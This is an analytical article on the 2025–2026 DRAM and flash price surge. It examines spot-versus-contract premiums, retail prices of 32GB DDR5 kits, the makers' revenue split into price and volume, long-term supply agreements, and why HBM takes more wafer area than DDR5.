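DDR4 prices kept falling. The 8Gb chip fell from about $46.80 in early November to $43.32 by November 24, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site. By November 27 it was at $42.71, down nearly 9% for the month (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*). The iXBT article *DDR4 начала дешеветь после рекордного скачка цен* describes this as the memory market's first decline in a year, but the same chip had also fallen from March to May.

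Holders of old stock had good reason to sell. The president of Macronix, a Taiwanese memory maker, said that many people had bought when prices were very low, that prices had since risen sixfold, and that they could make large profits even by selling carelessly. Holders also wanted cash before the end of the year. An analyst at the research firm Yole Group said that, with only modest price rises expected in 2027, those who kept their stock might earn less than 20% while paying for storage and risking a sudden reversal. These sales had begun between late spring and the summer, and Chinese module makers were especially active.

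*D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (서, 2026) reports that by mid-November suppliers were cutting prices to clear stock, customers were delaying purchases in the hope of a further drop, and DDR4 was the weakest part of the market. The head of a Taiwanese network-equipment company told 隋 that suppliers with stock insist prices won't fall while quietly lowering them.

Some Chinese cloud providers had also cut their orders for server DRAM, which added to the doubts about 2027. 권 reports that North American companies took the chips those providers gave up, so demand shifted between customers more than it fell.

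DDR4 prices also had further to fall than DDR5 prices. At the end of November, the 8Gb DDR4 chip cost $5.34 per gigabit on the spot market, 42% more than the 16Gb DDR5 chip at $3.77. In the contract market, the gap had been only 8% in September.

### The premium of spot over contract

Analysts often watch the premium, the percentage by which the spot price exceeds the contract price for the same chip. For the 8Gb DDR4 chip in early November, the latest contract price was October's $27.50:

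46.80 ÷ 27.50 ≈ 1.70, a premium of 70%

By November 27 the comparison was with November's contract price of $28, which HeadTopics reported:

42.71 ÷ 28.00 ≈ 1.53, a premium of 53%

The premiums below, calculated the same way, put that decline in context.

| Date (2026) | Spot price | Contract price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 24 | $34.00 | about $13 (March) | about 160% |
| June 9 | $35.90 | $21.00 (June) | 71% |
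| September 8 | $45.36 | $26.00 (September) | 74% |
| Early November | $46.80 | $27.50 (October) | 70% |
| November 27 | $42.71 | $28.00 (November) | 53% |

The premium fell most between March and June, when memory was getting more expensive. The spot price rose about 6% over that period, while the contract price rose about 62%. In November, nearly all of the drop in the premium came from a falling spot price. The premium would have shrunk to 55% even if the contract price had stayed at $27.50. A smaller premium is therefore a poor guide to where prices are going unless one knows which of the two prices moved.

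When falling spot prices shrink the premium, the memory makers' position weakens. Customers get more room to ask for lower contract prices or delay a purchase, as 이 points out. But a PC maker with a contract would still have paid 53% more on the spot market. The spot price would have to fall another 34% to reach the contract price of $28, which would take about four months at November's pace if contract prices didn't change. Other DDR4 chips had similar premiums. On November 5, the spot price of the 16Gb version was 57% above its late-September contract price.

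DDR5's spot price is closer to its contract price than DDR4's is. At the end of November, it was about 26% above September's contract price of $48, and contract prices have risen since. A fall in DDR5 spot prices like the one in DDR4 would therefore put pressure on contract prices sooner. DDR5 is also the more important product for new PCs and servers.

The size of the premium also doesn't measure how much large buyers pay or how much Samsung and SK Hynix earn. After the November share sell-off, the South Korean brokerage KB Securities argued that contract prices decide the two companies' results (reported in SBS's *KB증권 "삼전닉스 내년 D램값 40% 상승"…낸드도 30% 오를 듯*).

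Flash memory gives some idea of how long contract prices can hold steady after spot prices start to fall. The spot price of a common type of flash wafer fell 40% in eight months, from $22.83 in late March to about $20 in September and $13.79 by November 23. Yet TrendForce didn't expect overall flash contract prices to decline until early 2027, and then by 0–5%, according to TechRadar.

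## Shop prices: the 32GB DDR5 kit at $450

Tom's Hardware reported on October 14, 2026 that the cheapest 32GB DDR5-6000 kit in the US cost $449.97, and other price checks from that month are close to this figure. The article also said that memory prices had risen by more than 500% since the previous year, which is true only if the starting price is unusually low.

### How a lowest price is found

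Tom's Hardware's *The lowest priced RAM in 2026* (2026) tracks memory kits at the major US retailers and lists the lowest price for each combination of speed and capacity, regardless of brand. The site's staff also check the price of 32GB DDR5-6000 kits every day, according to Tom's Hardware's *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $400*. They use these kits as a benchmark because many people building gaming PCs want them. 32GB is enough for most games, and memory of this speed suits AMD's processors, whose memory controllers can run in sync with it. Faster kits cost more and can add a small delay on AMD machines.

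A reader could buy a kit at the lowest price, at least for a while, but a single shop's promotion can move that price. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Snag the least expensive 32GB DDR5-6000 memory kit available for only $429* recommended a kit from the module maker V-Color that needed a $40-off code to reach that price. Comparable kits with equally low latency cost about $70 more. Later that week, Shields reported in *This 32GB Corsair Vengeance DDR5-6000 memory is the cheapest kit available* that the V-Color kit had gone up to $439, the same price as a Corsair kit that also needed a code.

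In the week of Black Friday, Tom's Hardware gave three different lowest prices for this type of kit: $430 in its tracker, $439 in *The cheapest 32GB DDR5-6000 RAM kit on the market is on sale*, and $420 in *These are the four cheapest 32GB DDR5 memory kits we’ve found*. Each price depended on which discount codes the writer had found and what was in stock, so a difference of $10 or $20 between two dates is weak evidence of a trend.

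Stock was also limited. Tom's Hardware warns that the best deals can sell out within seconds and resellers and shopping bots take much of what is left. One V-Color kit went out of stock and came back within a few days. The lowest price may therefore apply to only a handful of kits.

The tracker follows memory sold on its own. Some shops sell it for less in a bundle with a processor or motherboard, so a shopper who needed those parts anyway could pay less than the tracked price.

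### The path from under $100

| Date | Price | Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | under $100 | Many 32GB DDR5 kits |
| Late November 2025 | $225 | V-Color DDR5-6400, with a code |
| January 2026 | $439 | One Corsair DDR5-6000 kit |
| Early June 2026 | $374.97 | Cheapest 32GB DDR5, with a code |
| August 17, 2026 | $392 | Cheapest DDR5-6000 |
| Late August 2026 | $400 | Cheapest DDR5-6000 |
| September 2026 | $429, then $439 | Cheapest DDR5-6000 deals found, with codes |
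| October 14, 2026 | $449.97 | Cheapest DDR5-6000 |
| October 16, 2026 | $454 | Cheapest DDR5-6000 |
| Late November 2026 | $419.99 | Cheapest DDR5-6000, with a code |

The first three rows are not strictly comparable with the rest because two of them give prices for particular kits, not the cheapest on the market. They still show that much of the rise came early. PC Gamer's *There's nothing we can do about RAM prices* recommended the V-Color kit at $225 in November 2025 and said it had cost half as much barely two months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *RAM prices show signs of levelling out albeit at inflated levels* reported that a Corsair kit on Amazon rose from just over $100 to $339, stayed there until January, and then rose again.

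Shop prices eased in the spring, as spot prices did. PC Gamer's *Yes, some DDR5 RAM prices have dropped recently* reported that another Corsair DDR5-6000 kit had fallen from about $440 to $370. The cheapest 32GB of DDR5 stayed around $320 for some time, then passed $350 and reached $374.97 in early June, according to Tom's Hardware's *32GB of DDR5 now costs $375 minimum* (2026). That was the lowest price for DDR5 of any speed, but all four kits at that price were DDR5-6000, so it can be compared with the October price, which was $75, or 20%, higher.

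The October record came at the end of a second, slower climb. The Corsair kit cost $439 in January and less in the spring, so a shopper who had held off since January missed the lower prices and faced roughly the January price again.

The record also differed by only a few dollars from other prices reported around the same time. During Amazon's sale in early October, Tom's Hardware's *These 32GB DDR5 memory kits are the cheapest available on the market* recommended a Corsair DDR5-6000 kit at $459.99, more than the "milestone" price of a week or so later. Two days after the $449.97 report, Engadget's *Here's how much RAM cost in 2020 vs. 2026* (2026) cited the tracker's price as $454.

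By late November the lowest price had dropped about $30. TechRadar's *Patriot's Viper Venom kit is the cheapest way to get 32GB* lists a Patriot kit at $419.99 after a $40 discount code. Without the code it cost $459.99, more than October's record. On Cyber Monday, November 30, the best DDR5-6000 deal in TechRadar's *Last-minute Cyber Monday RAM deals 2026* (2026) was a Lexar kit at $429.99, reduced from $529.99. These look like holiday discounts on prices that had not clearly fallen. The size of such a discount is a poor guide to how much a price has dropped, because some shops calculate the "previous" price from a 90-day average and others use an estimated value.

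### Is it up 500%?

The answer depends on the price one starts from.

| Starting price | What it is | Rise to $449.97 |
|---|---|---|
| $72 | Lowest price ever tracked for the type | 525% |
| $80 | Lowest price of one Corsair kit at Newegg | 462% |
| $90 | Usual price of another Corsair kit until November 2025 | 400% |
| $100 | Low end of the range in October 2025 | 350% |
| $200 | High end of that range | 125% |

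A rise of more than 500% to $450 requires a starting price below $75. Only the $72 price qualifies, and it is the lowest the tracker has ever recorded. Many kits never got that cheap. Tom's Hardware's *RAM price index 2026* (2026), an earlier version of the tracker, lists lowest-ever prices of $84 and $87 for two V-Color DDR5-6000 kits. Comparing the cheapest kit on an ordinary day in October with the lowest price ever recorded exaggerates the change.

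A better baseline is what an attentive shopper would have paid in an ordinary week. Tom's Hardware described kits that routinely cost less than $100 in mid-2025, and PC Gamer found that the Corsair kit had stayed around $90 on Amazon until November 2025. A rise from those prices to $450 is an increase of 350% to 400%. The twelve-month increase was smaller still, because kits already cost $100 to $200 by October 2025.

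None of this makes the increase small. At 350%, the kit costs four and a half times as much.

### Average prices and the German index

Most kits on sale cost more than the lowest price. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* compared the tracker with average prices from PCPartPicker, a site for planning PC builds. The cheapest 32GB DDR5-6000 kit cost $392, while the average was $572, or 46% more. Brand names, lighting and lower latency add to the price, and the average includes kits that few people would choose at that price. Tom's Hardware had complained in June that averages had become too noisy to be much use.

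The average had been $108 a year earlier, so it had risen 429%. The article's headline figure was 500%, but the largest increase among the six kinds of DDR5 kit in its comparison was 485%, for one of the 64GB types. Prices of very large kits had risen far more than that of the benchmark 32GB kit. The cheapest 128GB kit cost $3,399, ten times its record low and more than twice as much per gigabyte as the 32GB kit.

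*RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) put the average 32GB DDR5 kit in the US at about $675 and still rising at the end of November, while the lowest price was below its October level. Both can be true, because discount codes on a few kits lower the minimum but barely change the average.

DDR5 prices in German shops had risen 444% from their level before the shortage, not the 544% that TechRadar reported in October. The figure of 544 is an index value from the hardware site 3DCenter, which tracks the prices of about 20 DDR5 products using data from the comparison site Geizhals and sets their July 2025 level at 100. *За прошедший месяц DDR5 выросла в цене сильнее всего за этот год* (2026), an article on iXBT, states this baseline. An index of 544 therefore means that prices were 5.44 times as high as in July 2025.

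Other reports confirm this reading. IT Magazine's *Speicher(preis)-Krise schreitet munter voran* (2026) gives the average increase by January as 340%, and Digital Citizen's *German DDR5 Memory Prices Reach 448 Percent of July 2025 Levels* (2026) gives the January index as 440. When the index reached 486 in August, TrendForce's *Germany DDR5 Prices Near 5X YoY in August* (2026) described a typical kit as nearly 4.9 times as expensive. TechRadar's September article, *DDR5 RAM pricing appears to be spiralling out of control even more*, uses both versions, with "5.5x pricier" in the headline and "544% up" in the text.

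German prices rose by about the same percentage as American ones. *Noch kein Ende in Sicht* (Niederste-Berg, 2026) reported that a 32GB DDR5-6000 kit went from €75 in July 2025 to €393 in August 2026, up 424%. The American average for the same kind of kit rose 429% over almost the same period. German prices include value-added tax and American ones exclude sales tax, which makes the price levels harder to compare but doesn't affect the percentages.

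The index also followed the same pattern as American prices. It stood at 440 in January and February, slipped to 419 by June, then rose 30% in three months. The increase from August to September was the largest of the year.

A second German check, Günsch's *Speicherpreise im Check*, found in mid-October 2026 that memory kits cost more than five times as much as in September 2025. The percentage rises varied a good deal among individual 32GB DDR5 kits. A Crucial kit that had started at €84 was up 485%, while a Corsair kit that had started at €126 was up 375%. In euros the Corsair kit had risen more, by €473 against €406. Kits that started out cheap show the biggest percentage rises, which is another reason to distrust a figure based on the cheapest kit ever sold. One Kingston kit became cheaper between September and October 2026, falling from €593 to €579.

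### A kit that costs less than its chips

At September's reported contract price of $48 each, the sixteen chips in a typical 32GB DDR5 kit would come to:

16 × $48 = $768

The finished kit cost $449.97 in October, 41% less than $768. Even if everything else in the kit had been free, the chips could not have cost more than about $28 each. Pritchard's average kit price of $675 is also below $768.

The gap is fairly new. Hardwareluxx's *TeamGroup-CEO zur Speicherkrise* (2026) reports TrendForce's contract prices for the 16Gb DDR5 chip, which allow the same calculation for earlier dates.

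| Date | Contract price per chip | Sixteen chips | 32GB kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before summer 2025 | $4–6 | $64–96 | under $100 |
| October 2025 | $8.70 | $139 | $100–200 |
| January 2026 | about $30 | about $480 | $439 (one Corsair kit) |
| June 2026 | about $41 | about $656 | $374.97 |
| September 2026 | $48 | $768 | $429–439 |

Before the surge, kits and chips cost about what one would expect. Kit prices then jumped in the autumn of 2025, when spot prices were at times nearly double contract prices, and most of their rise was over by January. Contract prices kept climbing and rose well above kit prices.

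The gap is even wider for DDR4. Engadget found a new 32GB DDR4-3200 kit at $198 in October. At the September contract price of $3.25 per gigabit, its 256 gigabits of memory would cost $832, more than four times as much. According to the survey, large PC makers paid an average of $170 for an 8GB DDR4 laptop module in October, so 32GB would have cost them $680, more than three times the kit's retail price.

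Old stock is the most natural explanation. A module maker that bought chips in 2025 can sell a kit for $450 at a large profit. The Taiwanese company TeamGroup, whose kits are often among the cheapest, reported a gross margin of 49.27% for the third quarter of 2026. If it earned that margin on a $439 kit, then even before subtracting the shop's share, the kit's contents cost it less than $223, or about $14 a chip. The contract price was last that low in late 2025. This is a rough estimate at best, because business customers brought in 64.6% of TeamGroup's revenue in the first nine months of the year, and its margin on consumer kits may be quite different.

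German DDR4 prices also suggest that shops were selling old stock. According to iXBT, DDR4 and DDR3 together became 3.1% cheaper in German shops in the month to mid-September, as DDR4 contract prices were completing their 24% rise. Shops restocking at current prices would have had little reason to charge less.

But it is a bit hard to believe that old stock from 2025 could supply the cheapest kits for most of 2026. Some module makers may have had earlier contracts at lower prices. Others may use lower-grade chips, or chips from smaller makers, which cost less than the branded parts in the survey. The survey may also overstate what a large module maker pays. In the October list, the 8GB DDR4 laptop module cost 23% less than its eight chips would have, and the same discount would bring the $768 down to about $590, which is still $140 more than the kit.

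TeamGroup's chief executive, Gerry Chen, did not address the gap in the remarks that Hardwareluxx reported, and it remains unexplained. The gap does weaken the common complaint that retailers are taking advantage of the shortage. Tom's Hardware accuses them of this, as they did with graphics cards a few years ago, while PC Gamer thinks retailers can't control prices. A shop that sells a kit for far less than its chips would cost to replace is not obviously overcharging. If the chips are old, though, someone in the supply chain has made a very large profit on them.

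The gap also matters to buyers deciding whether to wait. If module makers' stock of cheaper chips has been holding kit prices down, kit prices could keep rising after contract prices level off, as the makers use up that stock and have to pay the current price.

### What shoppers could do

Buyers could save a little by choosing slower memory. On the day the DDR5-6000 kit cost $449.97, Corsair was selling a DDR5-4800 kit for $399, and a DDR5-5200 kit was $389.99 with a code in the early October sales. Bendle, in *Corsair's Vengeance RGB DDR5 32GB memory receives a $108 price cut*, recommended a DDR5-5600 kit at $409 and thought the average user would not notice the difference in most situations. These kits were about 9% to 13% cheaper than the DDR5-6000 kit, whose price had more than quadrupled. The slower kits had also become expensive, and the $399 one had once cost $80.

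By late November, shoppers could also save money by buying modules singly. Warwick (2026), in *Buying single sticks of DDR5 memory can save you more*, found 16GB modules on Amazon and Newegg for less than half the price of a kit of two. In August, by contrast, the cheapest 16GB of DDR5-6000 cost $239, about 61% of the price of 32GB. Buying singly also let a shopper start with one module and add a second later, though a computer runs somewhat slower with only one, and modules sold separately don't come as a matched pair.

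Bundles offered the largest discounts. In October, Newegg sold memory with a motherboard, a processor and sometimes a solid-state drive, saving buyers up to $358. Supply was unreliable, and Tom's Hardware had found hardly any bundles in September. Bundles save money only for buyers who need the other parts, so they suit people building a new PC but rarely help those upgrading one.

Prices of ready-built PCs had not fully caught up with memory prices, so a ready-built PC could be a better deal than the same parts bought separately, but these prices were rising too. In September, Dell raised the price of its XPS 13 laptop with 8GB of memory and 512GB of storage by $100, to $799, and introduced a model with half the storage at the old starting price of $699.

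DDR4 was by far the cheapest new memory. At $198 for 32GB, it cost less than half as much as DDR5-6000, although similar kits had cost $60 to $90 a year earlier. It makes most sense for someone who already owns a DDR4 computer. Tom's Hardware advised against building a new one because suitable processors and motherboards were hard to find, and AMD's current desktop platform accepts only DDR5. But in early June AMD announced the return of the Ryzen 7 5800X3D, an older gaming processor that uses DDR4, and Intel hinted that it would keep selling its DDR4-compatible chips for longer.

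Used DDR4 was even cheaper. Engadget found a 32GB Corsair kit that sold on eBay in September for $138.99 with shipping, $59 less than the cheapest new kit a month later. That was only one sale, and the price was still 46% more than a new kit had cost in 2020. Corsair's lifetime warranty generally doesn't pass to a second owner, so Engadget advises buyers to test used memory while they can still return it. It also warns against the cheap server modules in the same listings, because registered server memory can't simply replace ordinary memory in a desktop PC.

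## Company accounts: higher prices, little more memory

Most of the extra money that buyers paid for memory went to the chipmakers. Counterpoint Research put worldwide DRAM revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, according to TechRadar. TrendForce's total was similar, at $192.6 billion according to Evertiq. That is 365% more than the $41.4 billion TrendForce reported for the same quarter of 2025. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because both firms can start from the revenue that the big makers publish.

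### Splitting revenue into price and volume

A memory maker's revenue is its average price per bit multiplied by the number of bits it ships. When both change, the multiples combine in the same way:

revenue multiple = price multiple × volume multiple

Flash memory revenue grew in the third quarter of 2026 mostly because prices rose. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球 NAND 闪存营收环比增 23% 创新高* reports that the average price per bit rose about 16% from the previous quarter, while shipments rose 6%. Together, these increases account for the 23% growth in revenue (1.16 × 1.06 ≈ 1.23).

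News reports give a 369% rise in DRAM revenue over a year beside a rise of about 4% in bit shipments over a quarter, so the two figures can't be combined to find the rise in price per bit. IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* and Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) both give the 4% as a change from the previous quarter. TecnoAndroid's *CXMT scende al 9% nelle DRAM, Samsung accelera sulla produzione* mistakenly presents it as a yearly figure. The same article also describes Samsung's five-point gain in market share, which took a year, as the change in one quarter.

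Samsung's figures also support the quarterly reading. On its October earnings call, which 财联社 published in Chinese translation, the company said its DRAM shipments had grown by a low to mid single-digit percentage from the previous quarter.

The mistake matters because quarterly growth can be much smaller than annual growth. Flash shipments rose 6% in the quarter but 14% over the year.

For the quarter alone, TrendForce's 24.5% rise in DRAM revenue can be divided by Counterpoint's 4% rise in shipments:

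1.245 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.20

The average price of DRAM therefore rose by about 20% in three months. This estimate is rough because it combines two firms' data, but Samsung reported the same 20% rise in its own average price.

The yearly split needs a yearly figure for shipments, and the nearest thing to one is a forecast. In March 2026 Counterpoint expected the DRAM output of five makers, including the big three, to grow 26% that year, according to PC Gamer's *Terrible news, everyone*. Using that figure:

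4.69 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 3.7

Shipments may well have grown by less. In the last quarter of 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix each shipped only a few percent more than in the previous quarter, and Micron shipped about 4% less. TrendForce called growth in the second quarter of 2026 modest. If shipments rose only 4% over the whole year, the average price would be 4.5 times what it was a year earlier. The average gigabit of DRAM probably cost between 3.7 and 4.5 times as much as a year earlier.

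Higher prices account for nearly all of the increase in revenue at either end of that range. At late-2025 prices, selling 26% more memory would have raised the industry's quarterly revenue by about $11 billion, but the actual increase was $151 billion.

These multiples are lower than the 5.3 that TrendForce's contract surveys imply for conventional DRAM over the same year. This is expected, because the multiples are averages that include HBM and the special deals missing from the surveys.

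TechRadar gives a much larger multiple, citing a note by Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, that DRAM once cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit and now costs about $2, which would be a seven- to tenfold rise. The lower price can't be the average for the third quarter of 2025. At 30 cents per gigabit, that quarter's $41.4 billion would have bought 138 billion gigabits, while $200 billion at Counterpoint's latest average of $1.90 buys about 105 billion. Shipments would have had to fall by about a quarter, and nobody has reported a drop close to that size. Hwang was presumably referring to an earlier low.

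A shift toward more expensive products can also raise the average price, but this effect seems to have been small over the year. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue from DDR memory rose 500% and revenue from LPDDR rose almost 400%. The product mix can still matter a good deal for one company in one quarter. Samsung's sales of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, at least tripled in the third quarter, and TrendForce attributes the rise in Samsung's average price to them, so part of the 20% increase came from a change in what Samsung sold.

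### Who gained

All the DRAM makers earned far more revenue, but some gained more than others. The table gives TrendForce's revenue figures in billions of dollars. The companies' second-quarter figures are calculated from their third-quarter revenue and growth rates, and their first-quarter figures come from Evertiq (2026).

| Maker | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Multiple over the year |
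|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 13.5 | 19.3 | 37.3 | 61.0 | 72.8 | 5.4 |
| SK Hynix | 13.8 | 17.2 | 28.0 | 38.6 | 55.3 | 4.0 |
| Micron | 10.7 | 12.0 | 21.8 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 3.7 |
| Nanya | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Winbond | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| All makers | 41.4 | 53.6 | 97.0 | 154.7 | 192.6 | 4.7 |

The two small Taiwanese companies had the largest percentage gains. TrendForce describes them as filling gaps that the big three left when they moved to newer production processes. Evidently, a company could profit from the shortage without selling the most advanced AI memory.

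SK Hynix started the period slightly ahead of Samsung and ended it $17 billion a quarter behind. Falling HBM contract prices held down its average price in the first quarter of 2026, and its long-term contracts did so in the second.

#### Samsung

Samsung's operating profit for July to September was 107.4 trillion won, about $80 billion. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) reports a 783% increase from a year earlier. The chip division earned 106.5 trillion won of that profit on revenue of 147.1 trillion, an operating margin of 72%. The division also designs processors and makes chips for other companies, so the margin on memory alone is uncertain.

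Samsung said the result would have been about 10 trillion won higher if the dollar and other currencies had not weakened from the previous quarter.

The phone business lost money over the same three months. Mathur (2026), in *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns*, reports an operating loss of 0.6 trillion won for mobile phones and networks, despite higher revenue. Some reports give a loss of 0.8 trillion won. RTTNews' *Samsung Q3 Operating Income Surges* (2026) attributes that loss to the whole device division, which includes the phone business, while Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* attributes it to mobile devices alone.

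TechRadar reports that rising memory costs caused the phone loss. The surge thus affected Samsung as both a seller and a user of memory, but the chip division's profit was nearly 180 times the phone loss.

Samsung's figures for price and volume don't quite fit TrendForce's estimate of its revenue. A 20% higher average price and 2% to 5% more bits should have raised DRAM revenue by 22% to 26%, but TrendForce estimates that it rose 19.4%. Any split between price and volume could therefore be off by several percentage points. An error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion, because price growth was several times volume growth on either set of numbers.

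Shareholders will receive a large part of the gain. Samsung plans to return 90 to 110 trillion won to them for 2026 through dividends and share buybacks, and to spend 84.4 trillion won on factories and equipment.

#### SK Hynix and Micron

SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83 trillion won in the same quarter, up 632% from a year earlier. Its revenue passed 100 trillion won for the first time, so its operating margin was below 83%. TrendForce found that SK Hynix's average price rose the most of the big three, thanks to steep increases for cloud providers. Its DRAM revenue grew 43.4% in the quarter. If its shipments grew at the industry's rate of about 4%, its average price rose by roughly 38%, nearly twice Samsung's increase. In flash, according to Counterpoint, SK Hynix shipped about as much as in the previous quarter and charged about 20% more for it.

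Micron's financial year ends earlier, so its comparable quarter ran from June to August. Revenue rose 379% to $54.23 billion. The gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after paying to make the goods, was 86.8%, so the memory Micron sold had cost about $7.2 billion to produce.

Higher production costs cannot be the main reason for the high prices. Micron's quarterly revenue had grown by about $43 billion in a year. Even if all $7.2 billion of its production costs had been new, they would account for only a sixth of that growth.

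Micron's DRAM revenue rose 10.4% in the third quarter, the slowest growth of the three. If its shipments also grew by 4%, its average price rose about 6%. Its flash prices rose about 30% and its flash shipments about 10%. Earlier in the surge, in the last quarter of 2025, Micron's DRAM revenue grew 12.4% even though its shipments fell about 4%, because its average price rose about 17%.

These accounts don't show why buyers agreed to pay the higher prices. A jump in demand from AI companies would produce high prices, slow growth in shipments and record profits, but so would panic buying or an agreement among the makers to hold back supply. The makers credit AI, and their customers' orders lend that explanation some support.

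Sales figures, such as Samsung's revenue, also include memory that customers have bought but not yet put to use. In July, DRAMeXchange reported that American cloud providers' stocks of DRAM had grown during the second quarter because a CPU shortage was delaying server assembly. The providers kept buying because they expected memory to be scarce in 2027.

### How long-term agreements work

Under a long-term agreement, a customer commits to buying memory for several years and the maker commits to supplying it. Two kinds of clause in these agreements matter most.

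The first limits the price. In some agreements the price can move with the market only within a set range, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢*. When the market price rises above that range, the customer pays the top of the range and the maker forgoes the difference.

The other is a duty to buy, which the industry calls take-or-pay. The customer must pay for the agreed quantity even if it no longer wants the memory. This partly protects the maker from the glut that usually follows a memory boom. In return, the customer gets priority during a shortage.

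Micron has 26 contracts of this kind and expects over 35% of its sales between now and 2030 to fall under them. Customers have backed them with $32 billion in commitments. At Micron's current rate of sales, 35% of revenue is about $19 billion a quarter, so the $32 billion equals less than two quarters of the sales under contract. For the years after that, Micron depends on customers honoring the contracts or on being able to enforce them.

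SK Hynix has agreements with 14 major customers for at least half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*. Press coverage also claimed that its output is sold out until 2029, but 권 explains that SK Hynix reached that date by counting deals it was still negotiating as well as those it had signed.

Samsung wants long-term contracts for 60% to 70% of its capacity by 2030. Mediafax correctly describes this as a goal, but according to the summary above 财联社's translation of the earnings call, Samsung is already locking in that share. Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027.

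The makers' percentages can't be ranked against each other. Micron counts revenue, SK Hynix counts capacity, and Samsung's number is a target.

Flash makers have signed similar deals. SanDisk has contracted about two-thirds of its shipments for its 2028 financial year to eight customers, under agreements worth at least $93.9 billion.

### Lower prices for some buyers, less memory for the rest

TrendForce says price rises were slowing at the end of 2026 partly because of the price ceilings, which cover nearly half of the DRAM that customers buy.

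A price ceiling on half the market also affects the other half. TrendForce forecasts that conventional DRAM prices will rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter. In the extreme case where capped prices didn't rise at all, and if the two halves were equal in value, uncapped prices would have to rise 20–30% to produce that average. The real gap is probably smaller, because capped prices can still rise within their range, but almost no buyer may see a bill rise by the average 10–15%.

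TrendForce predicted this split in July. It expected further increases in server memory prices to come mainly from customers without long-term agreements, and from memory that customers with agreements bought beyond their contracted amounts.

After negotiating their multi-year agreements, North American cloud providers ordered more RDIMMs, the standard memory modules for servers. TrendForce considers these additional orders the main reason that contract prices rose in the third quarter. The agreements therefore protected these companies from high prices on part of their memory while the companies bid up the price of the rest.

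SK Hynix's results suggest that long-term contracts can delay a price rise without preventing it. In the second quarter of 2026, its DRAM revenue grew by about 38%, while Samsung's grew by 63% and Micron's by 66%. TrendForce attributed SK Hynix's slower price growth to the structure of its long-term contracts. In the third quarter, SK Hynix sharply raised its prices to cloud providers and grew more than twice as fast as Samsung. By the fourth quarter, TrendForce was again reporting that price ranges had left some sellers' server memory prices behind the market.

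Quantity matters as much as price. When a maker has promised part of its output to certain customers, a shortage means everyone else gets less. If customers with contracts account for half of demand and the industry can make only 90% of what all customers want, those with contracts get their full orders and the rest get 80% of what they want.

The agreements leave less memory open to bidding, although they don't reduce the total supply, and a large cloud provider would probably outbid a laptop maker even without one. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* finds that the leading Korean and American suppliers are concentrating their capacity on their core cloud customers.

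PC makers had some protection in 2026 because memory makers had agreed on quantities with them and delivered those quarter by quarter. TrendForce warns that PC memory supply may shrink in 2027 as more capacity moves to servers. That prospect was supporting prices in late 2026. PC makers kept buying actively even though they expected expensive components to hurt laptop sales.

Long-term agreements could also keep memory expensive if demand for AI weakens. TechRadar argues that a slowdown would not quickly make memory cheaper for PC and phone buyers, because makers have already sold so much of their future output. The server DRAM orders that some Chinese cloud providers cut in the autumn were outside their long-term agreements, according to 권, which is slight evidence for this view. This was only a mild test, because North American companies took the chips. The current agreements have not been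 through a real fall in demand, when customers who had to pay for memory they couldn't use would have good reason to resell it or ask for new terms.

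## Factory arithmetic: how AI memory displaces ordinary memory

Mint attributes the price rise to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron diverting standard wafer capacity to HBM and to solid-state drives for data centers. This explanation can be checked against wafer counts and prices. The companies did divert capacity, but by 2026 AI's demand for ordinary server memory was probably raising prices more than the diversion was.

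Data-center drives have little effect on the price of a DDR5 kit. Makers produce flash and DRAM on different lines, so a wafer of data-center flash mostly displaces flash for laptops and phones. TrendForce expected demand for data-center drives, measured in bits, to grow more than 80% in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網. These drives also contain some DRAM, and late in the year drive makers were the main source of extra demand for consumer DRAM. HBM competes with DDR5 much more directly, because both start on the same kind of wafer.

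### Why a gigabit of HBM takes more wafer

A gigabit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabit of DDR5. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put this trade ratio at 3 to 1 and said it increases with each generation of HBM. By June 2026 Micron's figure was "more than three", according to S&P Global (2026). Sean (2026) reported in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* that TrendForce gave a range of three to four at an event in Seoul that November.

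Part of the extra area goes to connections. An HBM chip passes signals and power to the chips above and below it through thousands of tiny vertical channels called through-silicon vias, which take up room that could otherwise hold memory cells. HBM also gets its speed from moving data over many connections at once, and the circuits that drive them need space too. The number of data connections per stack doubled from 1,024 in HBM3E to 2,048 in HBM4, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：HBM4新規格拉高製造門檻 預期溢價幅度逾30%*. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) gives this as the reason HBM4 chips are larger.

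The maker then loses more of what it produces. It has to thin the chips, line them up and bond them, and one bad layer can ruin a stack in which every other chip works. Suppose each layer of a 12-layer stack has a 99% chance of going on properly. The chance that the whole stack works is:

0.99¹² ≈ 0.89

About 11% of the stacks would fail, taking mostly good chips with them.

Each stack also sits on a base die, a chip that passes signals between the memory and the processor. In HBM3E the base die was also a memory chip, so it used up more DRAM wafer. For HBM4, Samsung and SK Hynix work with contract chipmakers on a logic base die instead, which should save a little DRAM capacity.

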